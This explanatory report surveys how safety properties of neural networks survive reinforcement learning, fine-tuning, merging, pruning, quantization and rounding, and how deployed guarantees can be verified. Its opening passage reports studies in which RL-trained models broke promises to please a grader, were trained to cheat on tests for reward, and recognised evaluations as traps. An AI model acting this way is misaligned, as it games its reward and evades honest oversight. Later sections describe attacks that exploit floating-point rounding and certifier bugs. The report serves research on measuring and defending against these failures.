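| Stage of training | Promise broken when the grader is said to reward finishing | Promise broken when the grader is said to reward honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late model had become more responsive to the grader, not simply more dishonest, since it kept its promise more often than the early one when it believed that honesty would be rewarded. In tests on coding style, models also increasingly followed the grader's supposed preferences over those of users or developers as the run progressed, while their behaviour in conflicts that didn't involve the grader changed little. That makes it less likely that the late model had just become more willing to believe invented documents.

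Training the model gpt-oss-120b to cheat on tests for reward increased its average shift towards the grader from 33 to 86 points. More safety training might not reverse such a change, because a model that correctly predicts what the grader will reward already scores well, so the training has nothing to correct.

It is unclear how general the effect is. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate it on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and didn't find it. This was a course project on one model, but it shows that reinforcement learning doesn't always produce a detectable effect of this kind.

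### Why unrewarded traits spread

Training can strengthen a trait that the reward does not measure. Suppose the reward depends only on correctness and half of a model's answers flatter the user. Of the flattering answers, 60% are correct, compared with 50% of the others. If a round of training makes every correct answer 1.2 times as likely relative to a wrong one, the relative weight of flattering answers grows by a factor of 0.6 × 1.2 + 0.4 = 1.12, and that of the others by 0.5 × 1.2 + 0.5 = 1.10. The flattering share rises from 50% to 1.12/2.22 ≈ 50.5%. If training continues in this way until only correct answers remain, the share reaches 0.30/0.55 ≈ 55%.

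The Price equation, which comes from evolutionary biology, describes this in general. In its simplest form,

change in the trait's average = Cov(w, s) / average of w,

where s measures the trait in each answer, w is the factor by which training multiplies that answer's probability, and Cov is their covariance, which is positive when the two tend to be high together. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) applies the equation to reinforcement learning. In a simulation with 512 prompts and 16 possible answers to each, traits that correlated with the reward became more common and traits that correlated negatively became rarer, although the reward never depended on the trait itself.

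Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a related framework called Trait Selection Decomposition, which measures the separate training pressures that make a trait more or less common. The aim is to find and remove the pressure behind a bad trait instead of penalizing the trait once it appears. In the flattery example, that would mean finding out why flattering answers are more often correct and changing the tasks so that they no longer are.

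Training on more diverse tasks may also make reward-seeking more likely, even if it is very rare at the start. A habit that works in one kind of task is reinforced only there, but working out what the grader rewards can be reinforced in all of them. *Physics of RL* uses a toy model to make this argument, which is still a hypothesis about real models.

Reinforcement learning can also strengthen good traits. *Beneficial Trait RL* (Samyani and Jozdien, 2026) replicated an OpenAI result in which rewarding traits such as truthfulness in realistic scenarios improved behaviour on other alignment tests. After 100 training steps, a 20-billion-parameter model was also harder to push into a bad persona. The gains were much weaker on other models, possibly because the training data were too poor or because newer models had less room to improve. Developers therefore have to measure whether reinforcement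 learning is strengthening or eroding a model's safety.

### Measuring erosion

A developer should run the same tests just before and after each weight change, on the exact version that will be deployed. The prompts, judges and generation settings must stay the same, because small differences in any of them can look like a change in safety.

| What to compare | How | What a pass leaves open |
|---|---|---|
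| Refusal | Harmful answers to the same prompts, from several benchmarks and with two kinds of judge | Other kinds of prompt, and attackers who search for weak spots |
| Capability | Accuracy on the new task, and coherence of the replies to unsafe prompts | Whether a coherent reply is also safe |
| Over-refusal | Refusals of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones | Whether the model still refuses the harmful ones |
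| Tamper resistance, if the weights will be public | Steps and data needed to remove the safeguard, using several unrelated attacks | Any stronger or different attack |
| Dependence on the grader | Two copies trained to hold opposite beliefs about what the grader rewards | Beliefs that the documents failed to change |

Small test sets can miss real erosion. If harmful answers rise from 2% to 5% on 200 prompts, the count goes from 4 to 10, which could easily be chance. The same rise on 1,840 prompts, from 37 to 92, is very unlikely to be chance. Someone should also read a sample of the replies, particularly when the safety and coherence scores worsen together.

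Even if a model gives no harmful answers to 1,840 prompts, its true rate of harmful answers to prompts of that kind could still be about 0.16%. Damage can also start slowly and then accelerate, so a model that gives no harmful answers after a short fine-tuning run may still give them after a longer one.

Tests of a model trained with reinforcement learning are also less reliable because the model may recognize them. When Højmark and colleagues put the grader's preference directly in the prompt, some models treated it as a trap. One reasoned that it should side with users because graders would reward that, so it gave the same answer as a model that really did put users first.

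## Whether built-in properties survive fine-tuning and weight changes

Fine-tuning can erode refusal because refusal depends only on the weights. A mechanism outside the weights enforces a built-in property, so the property survives any change that leaves that mechanism in control. To predict how a change will affect a property, an engineer therefore has to find out where the system enforces it.

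Further training of the raw parameters can't break a built-in property that the parametrization enforces, as softplus does for positive weights, but one ordinary gradient step can break a property that the optimizer enforces. For example, a layer whose weight matrix is the identity has a spectral norm of 1. A step that adds 0.1 to one diagonal entry raises the norm to 1.1, and ten such layers give a Lipschitz bound of 2.6 instead of 1. Brau and colleagues warn that an ordinary update of this kind loses the bound for the whole model.

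A proof that a trained model has a property no longer applies once the weights are updated. Masks, projection layers and withheld inputs don't depend on the weights, so their guarantees last as long as the code that enforces them runs. The same is true of Sivaraman and colleagues' monotone envelope, which a solver computes separately for each prediction. It still works after fine-tuning, but if the network has become less monotone, the envelope has to change more of the network's predictions.

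### An adapter that bypasses the constraint

Suppose one weight in a monotone network has a raw parameter of −1.05. Softplus turns this into an effective weight of ln(1 + e^(−1.05)) ≈ 0.30. If fine-tuning lowers the raw parameter by 0.5, to −1.55, the effective weight falls to about 0.19, which is still positive.

A LoRA adapter normally adds its correction BA to the matrix that the layer multiplies by, which here is the effective one. If the correction to this weight is −0.5, the network computes with

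0.30 − 0.50 = −0.20.

Softplus is still in the code and still returns 0.30, so someone who inspects only the frozen layer will find nothing wrong. The network may still be monotone, because positive paths elsewhere can outweigh one negative weight, but the proof no longer applies.

The remedy is to put the adapter inside the parametrization:

W = softplus(V + BA),

where V is the frozen matrix of raw parameters. The same correction of −0.5 now gives 0.19. For an orthogonal matrix Q, a designer can multiply instead of adding, using Q·exp(BA − (BA)ᵀ). Both factors are orthogonal for every value of A and B, so their product is too.

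Another option is to leave the adapter outside but limit its size. *Norm-Bounded Low-Rank Adaptation* (Wang, Dvijotham and Manchester, 2025) gives a parametrization that caps the correction's norm, which is the most it can stretch any vector. The paper uses the cap to reduce forgetting, but it also limits the damage to a Lipschitz bound. The norm of a sum is at most the sum of the norms, so an orthogonal matrix plus a correction with a norm of at most 0.01 has a norm of at most 1.01. Over ten layers the bound rises to about 1.10, which shrinks the certified radius for a given margin by about a tenth. A cap is less useful for monotonicity, because even a tiny correction can turn a weight of 0.001 negative.

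### Evidence from equivariant models

The most direct experiments come from interatomic potentials, which chemists often fine-tune for a particular material. Equivariant potentials sort their internal quantities by how they respond to rotation. Scalars stay the same when the molecule turns, and vectors turn with it. In *Robust and Interpretable Adaptation of Equivariant Materials Foundation Models via Sparsity-Promoting Fine-Tuning*, Cho, Yi and colleagues (2026) explain that fixed coefficients determine how these quantities may combine, while the trainable weights only set the strength of each permitted combination. The network is equivariant whatever values those weights take, so full fine-tuning can't break the symmetry.

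A conventional adapter can break a model's built-in rotational symmetry because it passes all of a layer's numbers through one bottleneck, mixing scalars with vector components. Suppose it adds a tenth of a vector's x-component to a molecule's predicted energy. The vector (2, 0, 0) then adds 0.2. After the molecule makes a quarter turn, the vector is (0, 2, 0) and adds nothing, so the predicted energy depends on which way the molecule points.

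ELoRA, a method from 2025, avoids this by giving each type of quantity its own low-rank correction. *Magnitude-Modulated Equivariant Adapter for Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning of Equivariant Graph Neural Networks* (Jin, Yuan and Tao, 2026) restricts the adapter further. The adapter can change a vector only by multiplying it by a factor c, computed from the scalars. Rotating the molecule doesn't change c, and c(Rv) = R(cv) for every rotation R, so the adapter is equivariant whatever its weights are. The table shows average errors for aspirin after fine-tuning on 50 configurations.

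| Method | Keeps equivariance | Energy error (meV) | Force error (meV/Å) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional adapter | No | 11.0 | 26.3 |
| Full fine-tuning | Yes | 9.7 | 23.9 |
| ELoRA | Yes | 8.0 | 18.3 |
| Scaling adapter | Yes | 7.3 | 16.4 |

These figures measure prediction error, not how well each model preserves symmetry. Jin and colleagues attribute the conventional adapter's poor result to its broken symmetry, but full fine-tuning preserves the symmetry exactly and did only slightly better. With so few examples, much of the gain from the two equivariant adapters probably comes from reducing overfitting. When the starting model had been trained only on inorganic compounds, full fine-tuning did better than both, with a force error of 29.4 on aspirin against 31.1 for ELoRA and 31.9 for the scaling adapter. The adapters are provably equivariant in both cases, but their accuracy advantage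 depends on how much the new data differ from the original training data.

Cho and colleagues adjust the existing weights without adding a bottleneck, and push most of the changes to exactly zero. Updating about 3% of the parameters preserved the symmetry and matched or beat full fine-tuning and ELoRA on molecules and crystals.

*Fine-tuning MLIP foundation models* (Tompa, Varga-Umbrich and colleagues, 2026) tests whether learned properties survive fine-tuning in the same kind of network. It compares seven ways of fine-tuning MACE models, including a LoRA that never mixes types, and none of the seven can break the symmetry. But a potential also has to learn that atoms repel each other strongly at very short distances, and it has to stay accurate on materials outside the new dataset. Only replay, which mixes a broad set of other structures into the fine-tuning data, consistently preserved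 these abilities. The original model can label the replayed structures, so replay works even without access to the original training data.

### Lipschitz bounds and margins

A parametrization also preserves a classifier's Lipschitz bound through fine-tuning, but it doesn't preserve the margins, which are learned. If fine-tuning shrinks the margin of the cat image from 0.7 to 0.07, its certified radius falls from 0.49 to 0.05. A team that fine-tunes such a network should keep using a loss that rewards large margins and measure certified accuracy again on the original task.

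There is good reason to expect margins to shrink on old data. Ru, Cao and colleagues report in *Maintaining Adversarial Robustness in Continuous Learning* (2024) that robustness from defensive training is easily erased when a network's weights change to learn new tasks. Their method slows this loss by removing the part of each gradient that would most disturb the network's behaviour on earlier data, but it doesn't guarantee that the learned robustness will last.

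*CARTL* (2021) comes closer to a built-in bound. When adapting a robust image classifier to a new task, it replaces each weight matrix W in the last few layers with

β·W / σ(W),

where σ(W) is the spectral norm and β is a number the designer chooses. However far fine-tuning moves W, the layer's constant stays at β. The earlier layers have no such limit, so this restricts how much the final layers amplify a disturbance but doesn't certify the whole network.

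A model's accuracy doesn't show whether its Lipschitz bound still holds. *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Constants* (2025) compares two small image classifiers, both about 45% accurate, with Lipschitz bounds of 15.2 and 7,618.8. Attackers needed to change images more to fool the classifier with the lower bound. The paper also tested several ways of limiting weight norms during training, and one, spectral hammer, failed to keep the norms within the limit. Norms that the training algorithm is supposed to control therefore need checking even before fine-tuning.

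For monotone networks, the closest experiment comes from Cooper and colleagues, who added softplus constraints to a pre-trained T5-small and then fine-tuned it. Adding the constraints disrupted much of what the model had learned. Its loss started at 4.97, compared with 2.94 for the unconstrained version, and ended at 2.54, compared with 2.21. The constrained sublayers stayed monotone throughout, as the proof guarantees. But Cooper and colleagues did not fine-tune the finished model on a new task, so their results don't show how much of its resistance to attack would remain after such fine-tuning.

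There seems to be no published experiment that fine-tunes a Lipschitz or monotone network and a conventionally trained network on the same new data and compares how much of the property each retains. The proofs settle whether the bound survives, but nobody knows whether certified accuracy erodes more slowly than the robustness from adversarial training.

### Updating a verified network

When a proof no longer applies because the weights have changed, the simplest response is to run the verifier again. This took Liu and colleagues only seconds for a small monotone network, but larger networks may take too long to verify after every update.

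In *Provably Safe Model Updates*, Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025) instead prove the property once for a whole region of weights around the trained ones. Suppose a requirement holds whenever w₁ + w₂ ≥ 0, and the trained weights are 0.4 and 0.2. Their sum is 0.6, so both weights can fall by 0.3 without breaking the requirement, and the proof covers the region w₁ ≥ 0.1 and w₂ ≥ −0.1. If fine-tuning proposes 0.9 and −0.3, a projection raises the second weight to −0.1. The proposed weights also add up to 0.6 and so meet the requirement, but they lie outside the region. A simple shape like this takes little compute to check, but it always excludes some permissible updates.

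For real networks, an optimizer searches for the largest region it can certify, because a larger one leaves more room to learn the new task. The guarantee doesn't depend on the data or algorithm behind an update, so anyone with the list of limits can check new weights by comparing numbers. In the experiments, which included image recognition and hate-speech detection, the method matched or beat earlier ways of preventing forgetting. But it preserved average accuracy on the old task, which doesn't rule out rare dangerous outputs. The guarantee also holds only with a stated probability, because that accuracy was estimated from a sample.

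Other methods use the old proofs to guide retraining. *SHIELD* (2025) derives a condition on the update under which earlier robustness certificates remain valid, and adds a penalty to the loss to keep updates small enough to meet it. This works only if the penalty is strong enough, so the condition has to be checked after training. *Certified Continual Learning for Neural Network Regression* (2024) stores a network together with its certificates and uses the certificates to decide where to change the network. The method is meant to preserve correctness "as much as possible", which is useful but weaker than a guarantee.

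### Exported, merged, pruned and quantized weights

**Exporting** a model often discards the parametrization, so later fine-tuning can push a weight below zero. An engineer who has only the exported file can restore the protection by inverting softplus:

v = ln(eʷ − 1).

This turns 0.30 back into −1.05. A weight of exactly zero has no matching raw parameter, so the engineer has to freeze it or start it slightly above zero.

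**Merging** combines several fine-tuned versions of a model. The average of non-negative weights is non-negative, so averaging two monotone networks gives another monotone network, provided both have the same layout and constrain the same inputs in the same direction. Another common method adds each version's changes to the starting model, which can make weights negative. If a weight starts at 0.30 and two versions each lower it to 0.10, the merged weight is 0.30 − 0.20 − 0.20 = −0.10. Adding the changes to the raw parameters instead avoids this problem.

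Hu and colleagues point out that averaging orthogonal matrices breaks orthogonality. Averaging can't raise the norm above 1, so the Lipschitz bound survives, but the useful margins may not. For example, the average of a rotation by 0.5 radians and one by −0.5 multiplies every vector by 0.88. Large matrices from two models may agree in some directions and disagree like this in others. Ten such layers can shrink differences along the disagreeing directions to 27% of their length, along with any margins that depend on them. Hu and colleagues needed to average their network's current weights with earlier ones during training. They added up the small rotations made in between and applied half of the total to the earlier matrix. This keeps the matrix orthogonal as long as the truncated exponentials are accurate.

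Some adapters also cannot be merged into their base model. The scaling factors of Jin and colleagues change with the molecule, so their adapter has to keep running as separate code. A user can add ELoRA's corrections to the base weights because they are fixed matrices.

**Pruning** sets many weights to zero to save computation. A monotone network allows effective weights of zero, but setting a raw parameter to zero gives a weight of softplus(0) = 0.69, so the pruning tool has to act on the effective weights. Orthogonal matrices are more fragile because removing a single entry can raise the norm. The rotation with rows (0.878, 0.479) and (−0.479, 0.878) has a norm of 1, but removing the entry −0.479 raises it to 1.15. Ten layers pruned this way have a bound of about 4. Removing a whole row or column is safer because it can't raise the norm. Similarly, pruning preserves equivariance if it removes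 an entire vector, but not if it removes only the x-component.

**Quantization** stores numbers on a coarse grid, for example one with 256 values. Rounding on a fixed grid never reverses the order of two numbers, so a monotone network stays monotone, although its output now rises in steps. Monotonicity can fail when software chooses the grid separately for each input. For example, if an input consists of two numbers, x₁ and x₂, the grid step might be a quarter of the larger one and the output x₁ + 0.1x₂. When the numbers are 3 and 4, the step is 1 and the output is 3.4. Raising the second number to 5 makes the step 1.25, which rounds the 3 down to 2.5, and the output falls to 3.0. A Lipschitz bound needs recalculating after quantization, because rounding changes the norms of the weight matrices and makes the output jump.

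Rounding damages equivariance more than other built-in properties. *Quantized SO(3)-Equivariant Graph Neural Networks for Efficient Molecular Property Prediction* (2026) notes that rounding each component of a vector separately distorts its length and direction. With a step of 1, the vector (0.4, 0.4, 0) rounds to zero. But if it is first rotated by 45 degrees, it becomes (0.57, 0, 0), which rounds to (1, 0, 0), almost twice its original length.

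Zhou, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Preserving Continuous Symmetry in Discrete Spaces*, measured the effect of rounding on a potential for the molecule azobenzene. Naive 8-bit rounding raised the symmetry error in the forces from about 0 to 5.23 meV/Å, and a constant-energy simulation became unstable within 100 picoseconds. Their method rounds each vector's length separately and replaces its direction with the nearest one from a fixed list. It also retrains the network with a penalty on symmetry errors. With this method, the error fell to 0.15 meV/Å and the simulation stayed stable for a nanosecond.

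Zhou and colleagues attribute the failed simulation to broken symmetry, but naive rounding also raised the average force error from 21.2 to 102.4 meV/Å, which could explain the failure on its own. Their repaired model can't be exactly equivariant, because no finite list of directions contains every rotation of its members. The full-precision network was symmetric by construction, but the quantized one learned part of its symmetry, so its symmetry needs testing. A model that receives only distances between atoms avoids this problem, because rounding inside the network can't add information about orientation.

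### Deliberate removal

Built-in properties resist drift, but anyone who holds the weights and the code can remove them deliberately. They can delete the line that clips a force to 5 N, export the effective weights and train them without the constraint, or wrap the model in a program that changes its inputs and outputs. Deleting a layer requires no training, not even the short fine-tuning run that can remove a trained safeguard. Persistence can also be unwelcome, since Bober-Irizar and colleagues found in 2022 that behaviour hidden in an architecture can outlast full retraining.

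If the holder of the weights wants to remove the property, keeping it requires control over which code runs. With remote attestation, a secure processor computes a fingerprint of the program it loads and signs it with a key built into the chip. A hospital could refuse to send patient data unless the fingerprint matched the approved version. A developer could also encrypt the weights and release the decryption key only to a program with the right fingerprint, so a customer couldn't load them into an edited program. Attestation depends on the hardware being secure, and researchers have broken secure processors before. It also identifies the program but doesn't show that it is correct.

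With hosted access, the developer keeps the weights and code, and customers send inputs over a network. The developer can offer fine-tuning that changes only the raw parameters, so customers cannot add an adapter in the wrong place. This restricts customers but not the developer, who can change the model without telling anyone.

The simplest approach is often to put the limit in a system the model's owner doesn't control. A motor drive that can't deliver more than 5 N, or a bank server that rejects payments above a threshold, enforces its limit no matter which model sends the command. This approach suits limits on single outputs much better than it suits monotonicity or symmetry, which are relationships between the outputs for different inputs.

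In the table, "not guaranteed" means that the original proof no longer applies, although the property may still happen to hold.

| Property | Place of enforcement | Change | Does it survive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monotonicity | Softplus parametrization | Fine-tuning the raw parameters | Yes |
| Monotonicity | Softplus parametrization | Adapter on the effective weights, or fine-tuning an exported file | Not guaranteed |
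| Monotonicity | Non-negative effective weights | Averaging, pruning, or rounding on a fixed grid | Yes |
| Lipschitz bound of 1 | Parametrization | Fine-tuning the raw parameters | Yes, but margins may shrink |
| Lipschitz bound of 1 | Optimizer | One ordinary gradient step | Not guaranteed |
| Lipschitz bound of 1 | Orthogonal effective weights | Averaging two models | Yes, but orthogonality is lost and margins may shrink |
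| Lipschitz bound of 1 | Orthogonal effective weights | Pruning single entries, or quantization | Not guaranteed; recalculate the bound |
| Rotational symmetry | Fixed coefficients between layers | Full fine-tuning, or an adapter that keeps types apart | Yes |
| Rotational symmetry | Fixed coefficients between layers | Conventional adapter, or rounding each component | No |
| Any verified property | Proof for one set of weights | Any update | Only if the new weights lie in a certified region; otherwise repeat the proof |
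| Output limits | Projection layer after the network | Any change to the weights | Yes, while the layer runs |
| No direct use of an attribute | Missing input | Any change to the weights | Yes, but reliance on proxies may grow |
| Refusal | None; learned in training | Any update | Not guaranteed; test again |
| Any built-in property | Code that the owner can edit | Deliberate removal | No |

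## Checking that the guarantee holds in the deployed model

A guarantee that holds for any weights can still fail when the model runs, because the proof assumes exact arithmetic and computers round numbers. The program that issues the certificates can also have bugs.

### Why a proof about real numbers can fail

Many networks run in 32-bit floating point, which keeps 24 binary digits of each number, so the gaps between representable numbers widen as the numbers get larger. Near one million the gap is 0.0625. Suppose a network adds 1,000,000 to a value x in one layer and subtracts it again in the next. In exact arithmetic the result is x, and the Lipschitz constant is 1. In 32-bit arithmetic, 0.343 comes out as 0.3125 and 0.344 as 0.375, so a change of 0.001 in the input moves the output by 0.0625. A larger constant doesn't fix this, because two inputs on either side of the point where the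 rounding switches produce the same jump however close they are.

Rounding can cause errors both in the network and in the program that calculates the certified radius. Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022), in *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, exploited errors in the radius. For a linear classifier, the exact radius is |w·x + b| / ‖w‖, the distance from the input to the decision boundary. If the computed radius is slightly too large, some points within it lie across the boundary. Their attack, which should never succeed against a correct certificate, moves the input straight towards the boundary by the computed radius, then tries neighbouring floating-point values until one changes the classifier's answer.

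| Classifier | Source of the certificate | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Random linear classifiers | Exact formula | about 50% |
| Linear classifiers for handwritten digits | Exact formula | up to 23.2% |
| Small network, two digits | β-CROWN verifier | 2.6% |
| Ordinary network, ten digits | Mixed-integer solver | 15.8% |
| Digit classifier | Randomized smoothing | up to 21.1% |

These rates can overstate the attack's success, because the program measured the size of each change in ordinary floating point, which can round down. When Jin and colleagues used a guaranteed upper bound on the size instead, the success rate fell to about 5% on random linear classifiers and at most 0.16% on the linear digit classifiers. They didn't run this stricter test on neural networks.

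Subtracting a small safety margin from the radius is not a reliable fix, because the size of the overestimate depends on the model and the data. It was often tiny, in one case in the 13th decimal place, but in one constructed example it reached about 1,000. Interval arithmetic is a sound remedy for the radius calculation. It computes a lower and an upper bound at every step, always rounding outwards, and uses the final lower bound as the radius. With this method, the attack on random linear classifiers never succeeded.

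### Bugs in a published certifier

Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, found three flaws in a certifier that Leino and colleagues published for Lipschitz-bounded networks.

The first flaw made the computed Lipschitz constants too small. The program estimated a layer's spectral norm by repeatedly multiplying a vector by WᵀW and rescaling it to length 1. To avoid dividing by zero, it added 10⁻⁹ to the length before dividing. In a layer with a single weight of 10⁻⁵, the multiplied vector has a length of 10⁻¹⁰, so rescaling gives it a length of about 0.09 instead of 1, and the estimated norm is too low.

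To exploit this, Tobler and colleagues repeatedly halved the weights of an ordinary digit classifier's second-to-last layer while doubling those of its last. The network's answers stayed essentially the same, but the computed constants became tiny. At a radius of 1.58, the program reported a certified robust accuracy of 98.42%, almost equal to the original network's ordinary accuracy of 98.45%. Attacks within that radius changed the answer for 8,682 of the 10,000 test images, all of which the program had certified as robust.

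The second flaw was that the program, when looking for the runner-up, discarded every class whose score equalled the top score. If all the classes tied, no runner-up remained and the program certified the answer at any radius, even though the smallest change can flip the answer in a tie. An attacker who knows the weights can search for an input that produces such a tie. The third flaw was that rounding turned the constants of networks with extremely small weights into zero, so the program again certified every answer.

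The estimation method is unsafe even without these bugs, because it approaches the spectral norm from below. Tobler and colleagues replaced it with Gram iteration, which approaches from above. Gram iteration uses the Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of the squared entries), which is never smaller than the spectral norm. For example, a matrix with 2 and 1 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere has a spectral norm of 2 and a Frobenius norm of √5 ≈ 2.24. Multiplying a matrix by its own transpose squares the spectral norm, so the square root of the new matrix's Frobenius norm is also an upper bound on the original spectral norm. In this example, the new Frobenius norm is √17, which gives a bound of about 2.03. Another round gives 2.001.

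The new certifier is written in Dafny, a language with a verifier that checks code against a formal specification, and uses exact fractions throughout. On a digit-recognition network trained for robustness, it certified 95.74% of test images at radius 0.3, 0.02 percentage points fewer than the older program. Users no longer have to trust the certifier's code, norm estimates or rounding, but they still have to trust Dafny itself, a few textbook facts about matrices that the proof assumes, and the specification's description of the network. That description is slightly wrong for any deployed model because it assumes the network computes in exact real arithmetic.

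### Allowing for rounding in the network

Murray found that even this verified program issued false certificates. For ordinary networks, they appeared only at radii up to about two millionths, and a search of the test images at the usual radii found none. Murray then added a bias of one million to every unit in a digit network's last hidden layer and cancelled it in the output layer, much as in the example above. The network was still 98.33% accurate and the program still certified 9,549 of 10,000 images, but an attack proved 24 of those certificates false. A similar change to a CIFAR-10 network produced 370 false certificates, 7.9% of those issued. The risk is therefore greatest when the weights come from an unknown source.

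Murray's own method accounts for the network's rounding in five steps.

1. **Keep the exact constant.** The program computes the Lipschitz constant L of the margin as if the network used real numbers.
2. **Bound the drift separately.** Let Dₖ be the furthest that rounding can push layer k's outputs from their exact values, for any input within the radius ε. Then Dₖ = aₖDₖ₋₁ + bₖ, starting from D₀ = 0. The factor aₖ is roughly the layer's spectral norm, and bₖ is the new rounding error, which grows with the numbers in the layer.
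3. **Rule out overflow.** The rounding rules apply only below the format's largest number, about 3.4 × 10³⁸ for 32 bits. Before computing each Dₖ, the program checks that no product or sum in that layer can exceed it.
4. **Bound the norms from above.** Gram iteration runs in fast 64-bit arithmetic, and the program adds a bound on the rounding error of every multiplication. This took about 20 seconds for the CIFAR-10 network, compared with 19 hours using exact fractions.
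5. **Subtract the errors from the margin.** The program certifies an answer only if, for every rival class,

computed margin − Lε − E₁ − E₂ > 0.

Here E₁ is an upper bound on the error in the margin at the original input, where rounding may have made the margin look too large. E₂ is an upper bound on the error at any altered input, where rounding may make the margin too small. With a margin of 0.70, Lε = 0.60, and errors of 0.02 and 0.03, the remainder is 0.05, so the answer passes.

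The new check rejected every known false certificate. It lowered the certified share only from 95.7% to 95.5% on the digit network, but from 46.1% to 18.9% on CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 drop was larger because the inputs are much larger vectors relative to the radius, which increases the worst-case rounding bound. Network size isn't the cause, since a network with the same architecture lost about one point on handwritten characters. Measuring the actual drift against a 64-bit copy before deployment raised the CIFAR-10 share to 33.0%. In 16-bit arithmetic the method certified nothing, which is a serious limitation because many large models run at 16 bits or fewer.

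A proof assistant has checked Murray's theorems but not the 2,000 lines of Python that apply them. The theorems also don't cover activations that round, such as the sigmoid, or chips that depart from the standard rounding rules. Tobler and colleagues have verified code, but it doesn't account for the network's rounding.

### Proving a property after training

If the architecture doesn't guarantee a property, a verifier can try to prove it for the trained weights. Given enough time, a complete verifier will find either a proof or a counterexample. For ReLU networks, this problem is NP-complete. Counterexamples are easy to check, because the network is a linear formula once we know which units are active. Finding one can be as hard as solving 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of three-part logical clauses.

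The reason is that a ReLU network can encode the puzzle. If a, b and c are each 0 or 1, then

1 − ReLU(c − a − b)

is 1 when the clause "a or b or not c" is true and 0 when it's false. For an input x between 0 and 1, x − ReLU(2x − 1) is zero only at 0 and 1, so a second output can exclude fractions. A verifier that could quickly decide whether all the clauses can equal 1 would solve the puzzle, and nobody knows a method that is fast on every puzzle.

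Relaxed verifiers save time by calculating with ranges. Suppose x lies between 0 and 1 and the property is that ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(x) never exceeds 1.5. The difference is always 1, so the property holds. But the first term ranges from 1 to 2 and the second from 0 to 1, so treating them separately gives a range of 0 to 2, which is too wide to prove the property. A relaxed verifier then reports "unknown". A complete verifier can split the inputs at 0.5, which gives a range of 0.5 to 1.5 on each half and proves the property. The number of splits can grow exponentially with the size of the network.

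An annual competition measures how well tools for verifying neural networks work in practice. The organizers run every tool on equal-cost hardware, and in 2025 participants had to fix their settings before seeing the final tests, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025). *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the 2026 winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of 3,373 tasks in the main track, with an average time limit of just over two minutes.

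The networks ranged from about 100 parameters to 138 million, but size is a poor measure of difficulty. Some tasks on the largest network altered only one pixel, while the transformers in the image-classification benchmark had about 70,000 parameters and two or three layers. A harder test used six image classifiers trained to be easy to certify. A Lipschitz certificate takes milliseconds, but α,β-CROWN ran out of time on 2,994 of 60,000 images with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. For the worst model, it ran out of time on 14% of images.

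Verifiers also make mistakes. Ladner and colleagues counted 94 results from NeuralSAT, which came fourth in the competition, that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. The winner had one such result, and the runner-up, Vibecheck, had none, although its developers used an AI coding tool to write it in two months. Counting these errors requires knowing the right answers, so the competition includes logic puzzles with known solutions and networks with deliberately hidden counterexamples.

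### Making the check cheap with SMLE

*SMLE* (Francobaldi and Lombardi, 2025) adds simple bounding models to a large network so that verification no longer depends on the network's size. The large network h turns the input x into a list of numbers z. Two much simpler models calculate a lower and an upper limit for each number, the program clips z to those limits, and a linear layer g produces the output. The verifier leaves out h and lets z take any value between the limits.

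Suppose x lies between 0 and 1, the output must not exceed 5, and the limits on z are 0 and 1 + x. If g(z) = 2z + 0.5, the highest possible output is 4.5, so the property holds whatever h computes. If g(z) = 3z, the verifier finds a possible output of 6, at z = 2. This is inconclusive because h may never produce a z that large, but the training program treats it as a violation. It makes the smallest change to g that removes the violation, giving g(z) = 2.6z − 0.2, and checks again. When the limits are linear and the property consists of linear inequalities, each check takes polynomial time.

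In Francobaldi and Lombardi's experiments, described in the extended version, every SMLE model passed its final check. In the worst settings, ordinary networks trained on corrected labels broke the rules on more than half of the test cases. SMLE models took about twice as long to run and were often slightly less accurate. Correcting every output at run time gave the same guarantee but was up to about 8,000 times slower than an ordinary network.

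Since the proof doesn't depend on h, fine-tuning h can't invalidate it as long as the limits and g stay fixed. SMLE therefore combines construction with verification. It suits rules about one input at a time, such as a ban on two labels appearing together, but not monotonicity or stability around each image. Francobaldi and Lombardi leave floating-point errors to future work.

For other networks, a small weight change doesn't always mean verifying the network again from scratch. Murray mentions differential verification, which bounds how far a pruned or quantized network's outputs can differ from the original's over a region of inputs. If the original margin is at least 0.2 throughout the region and the two networks' margins differ by at most 0.05, the new margin is at least 0.15. These methods assume exact arithmetic for both networks, so the 0.15 margin must also cover rounding error.

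### An acceptance procedure

A reviewer should test the exact file, library and hardware that will run in service.

1. **Restate the property for the deployed number format.** "The score never falls as income rises" might become "the score never falls by more than 0.000001 in 32-bit arithmetic, for incomes in whole cents". The tolerance should come from a rounding bound, not from whatever the tests happen to show. The statement should also name the library version and the hardware, because a borderline counterexample can appear or disappear when either changes.
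2. **Search for violations.** Random inputs catch crude errors, such as a reversed sign. Finding rarer ones takes an attack that follows gradients and then tries neighbouring floating-point values. The tests should include ties, zeros and extreme values. For a certifier of ReLU networks without biases, halving one layer's weights and doubling the next layer's should leave every radius almost unchanged.
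3. **Check the code path that enforces the property.** The reviewer replaces the trained raw parameters with random ones and repeats the search. A property by construction must still hold, however useless the model's answers have become. For an output limit, the reviewer should also send a forbidden value through every route to the output, including any fallback that runs after an error.
4. **Repeat after every conversion.** Exporting, merging, pruning, quantizing and moving to a new chip all count. Running the same inputs through the old and new versions shows how much the outputs have moved, though only a proof can bound the largest difference.

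| What the results show | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| Tiny violations that shrink when the same weights run in 64-bit arithmetic | Rounding that the proof or the tolerance doesn't cover |
| Violations of the same size in 64-bit arithmetic | A bug, a wrong formula or a bypassed constraint |
| No violations with trained weights, but many with random ones | The model learned the property and nothing enforces it |
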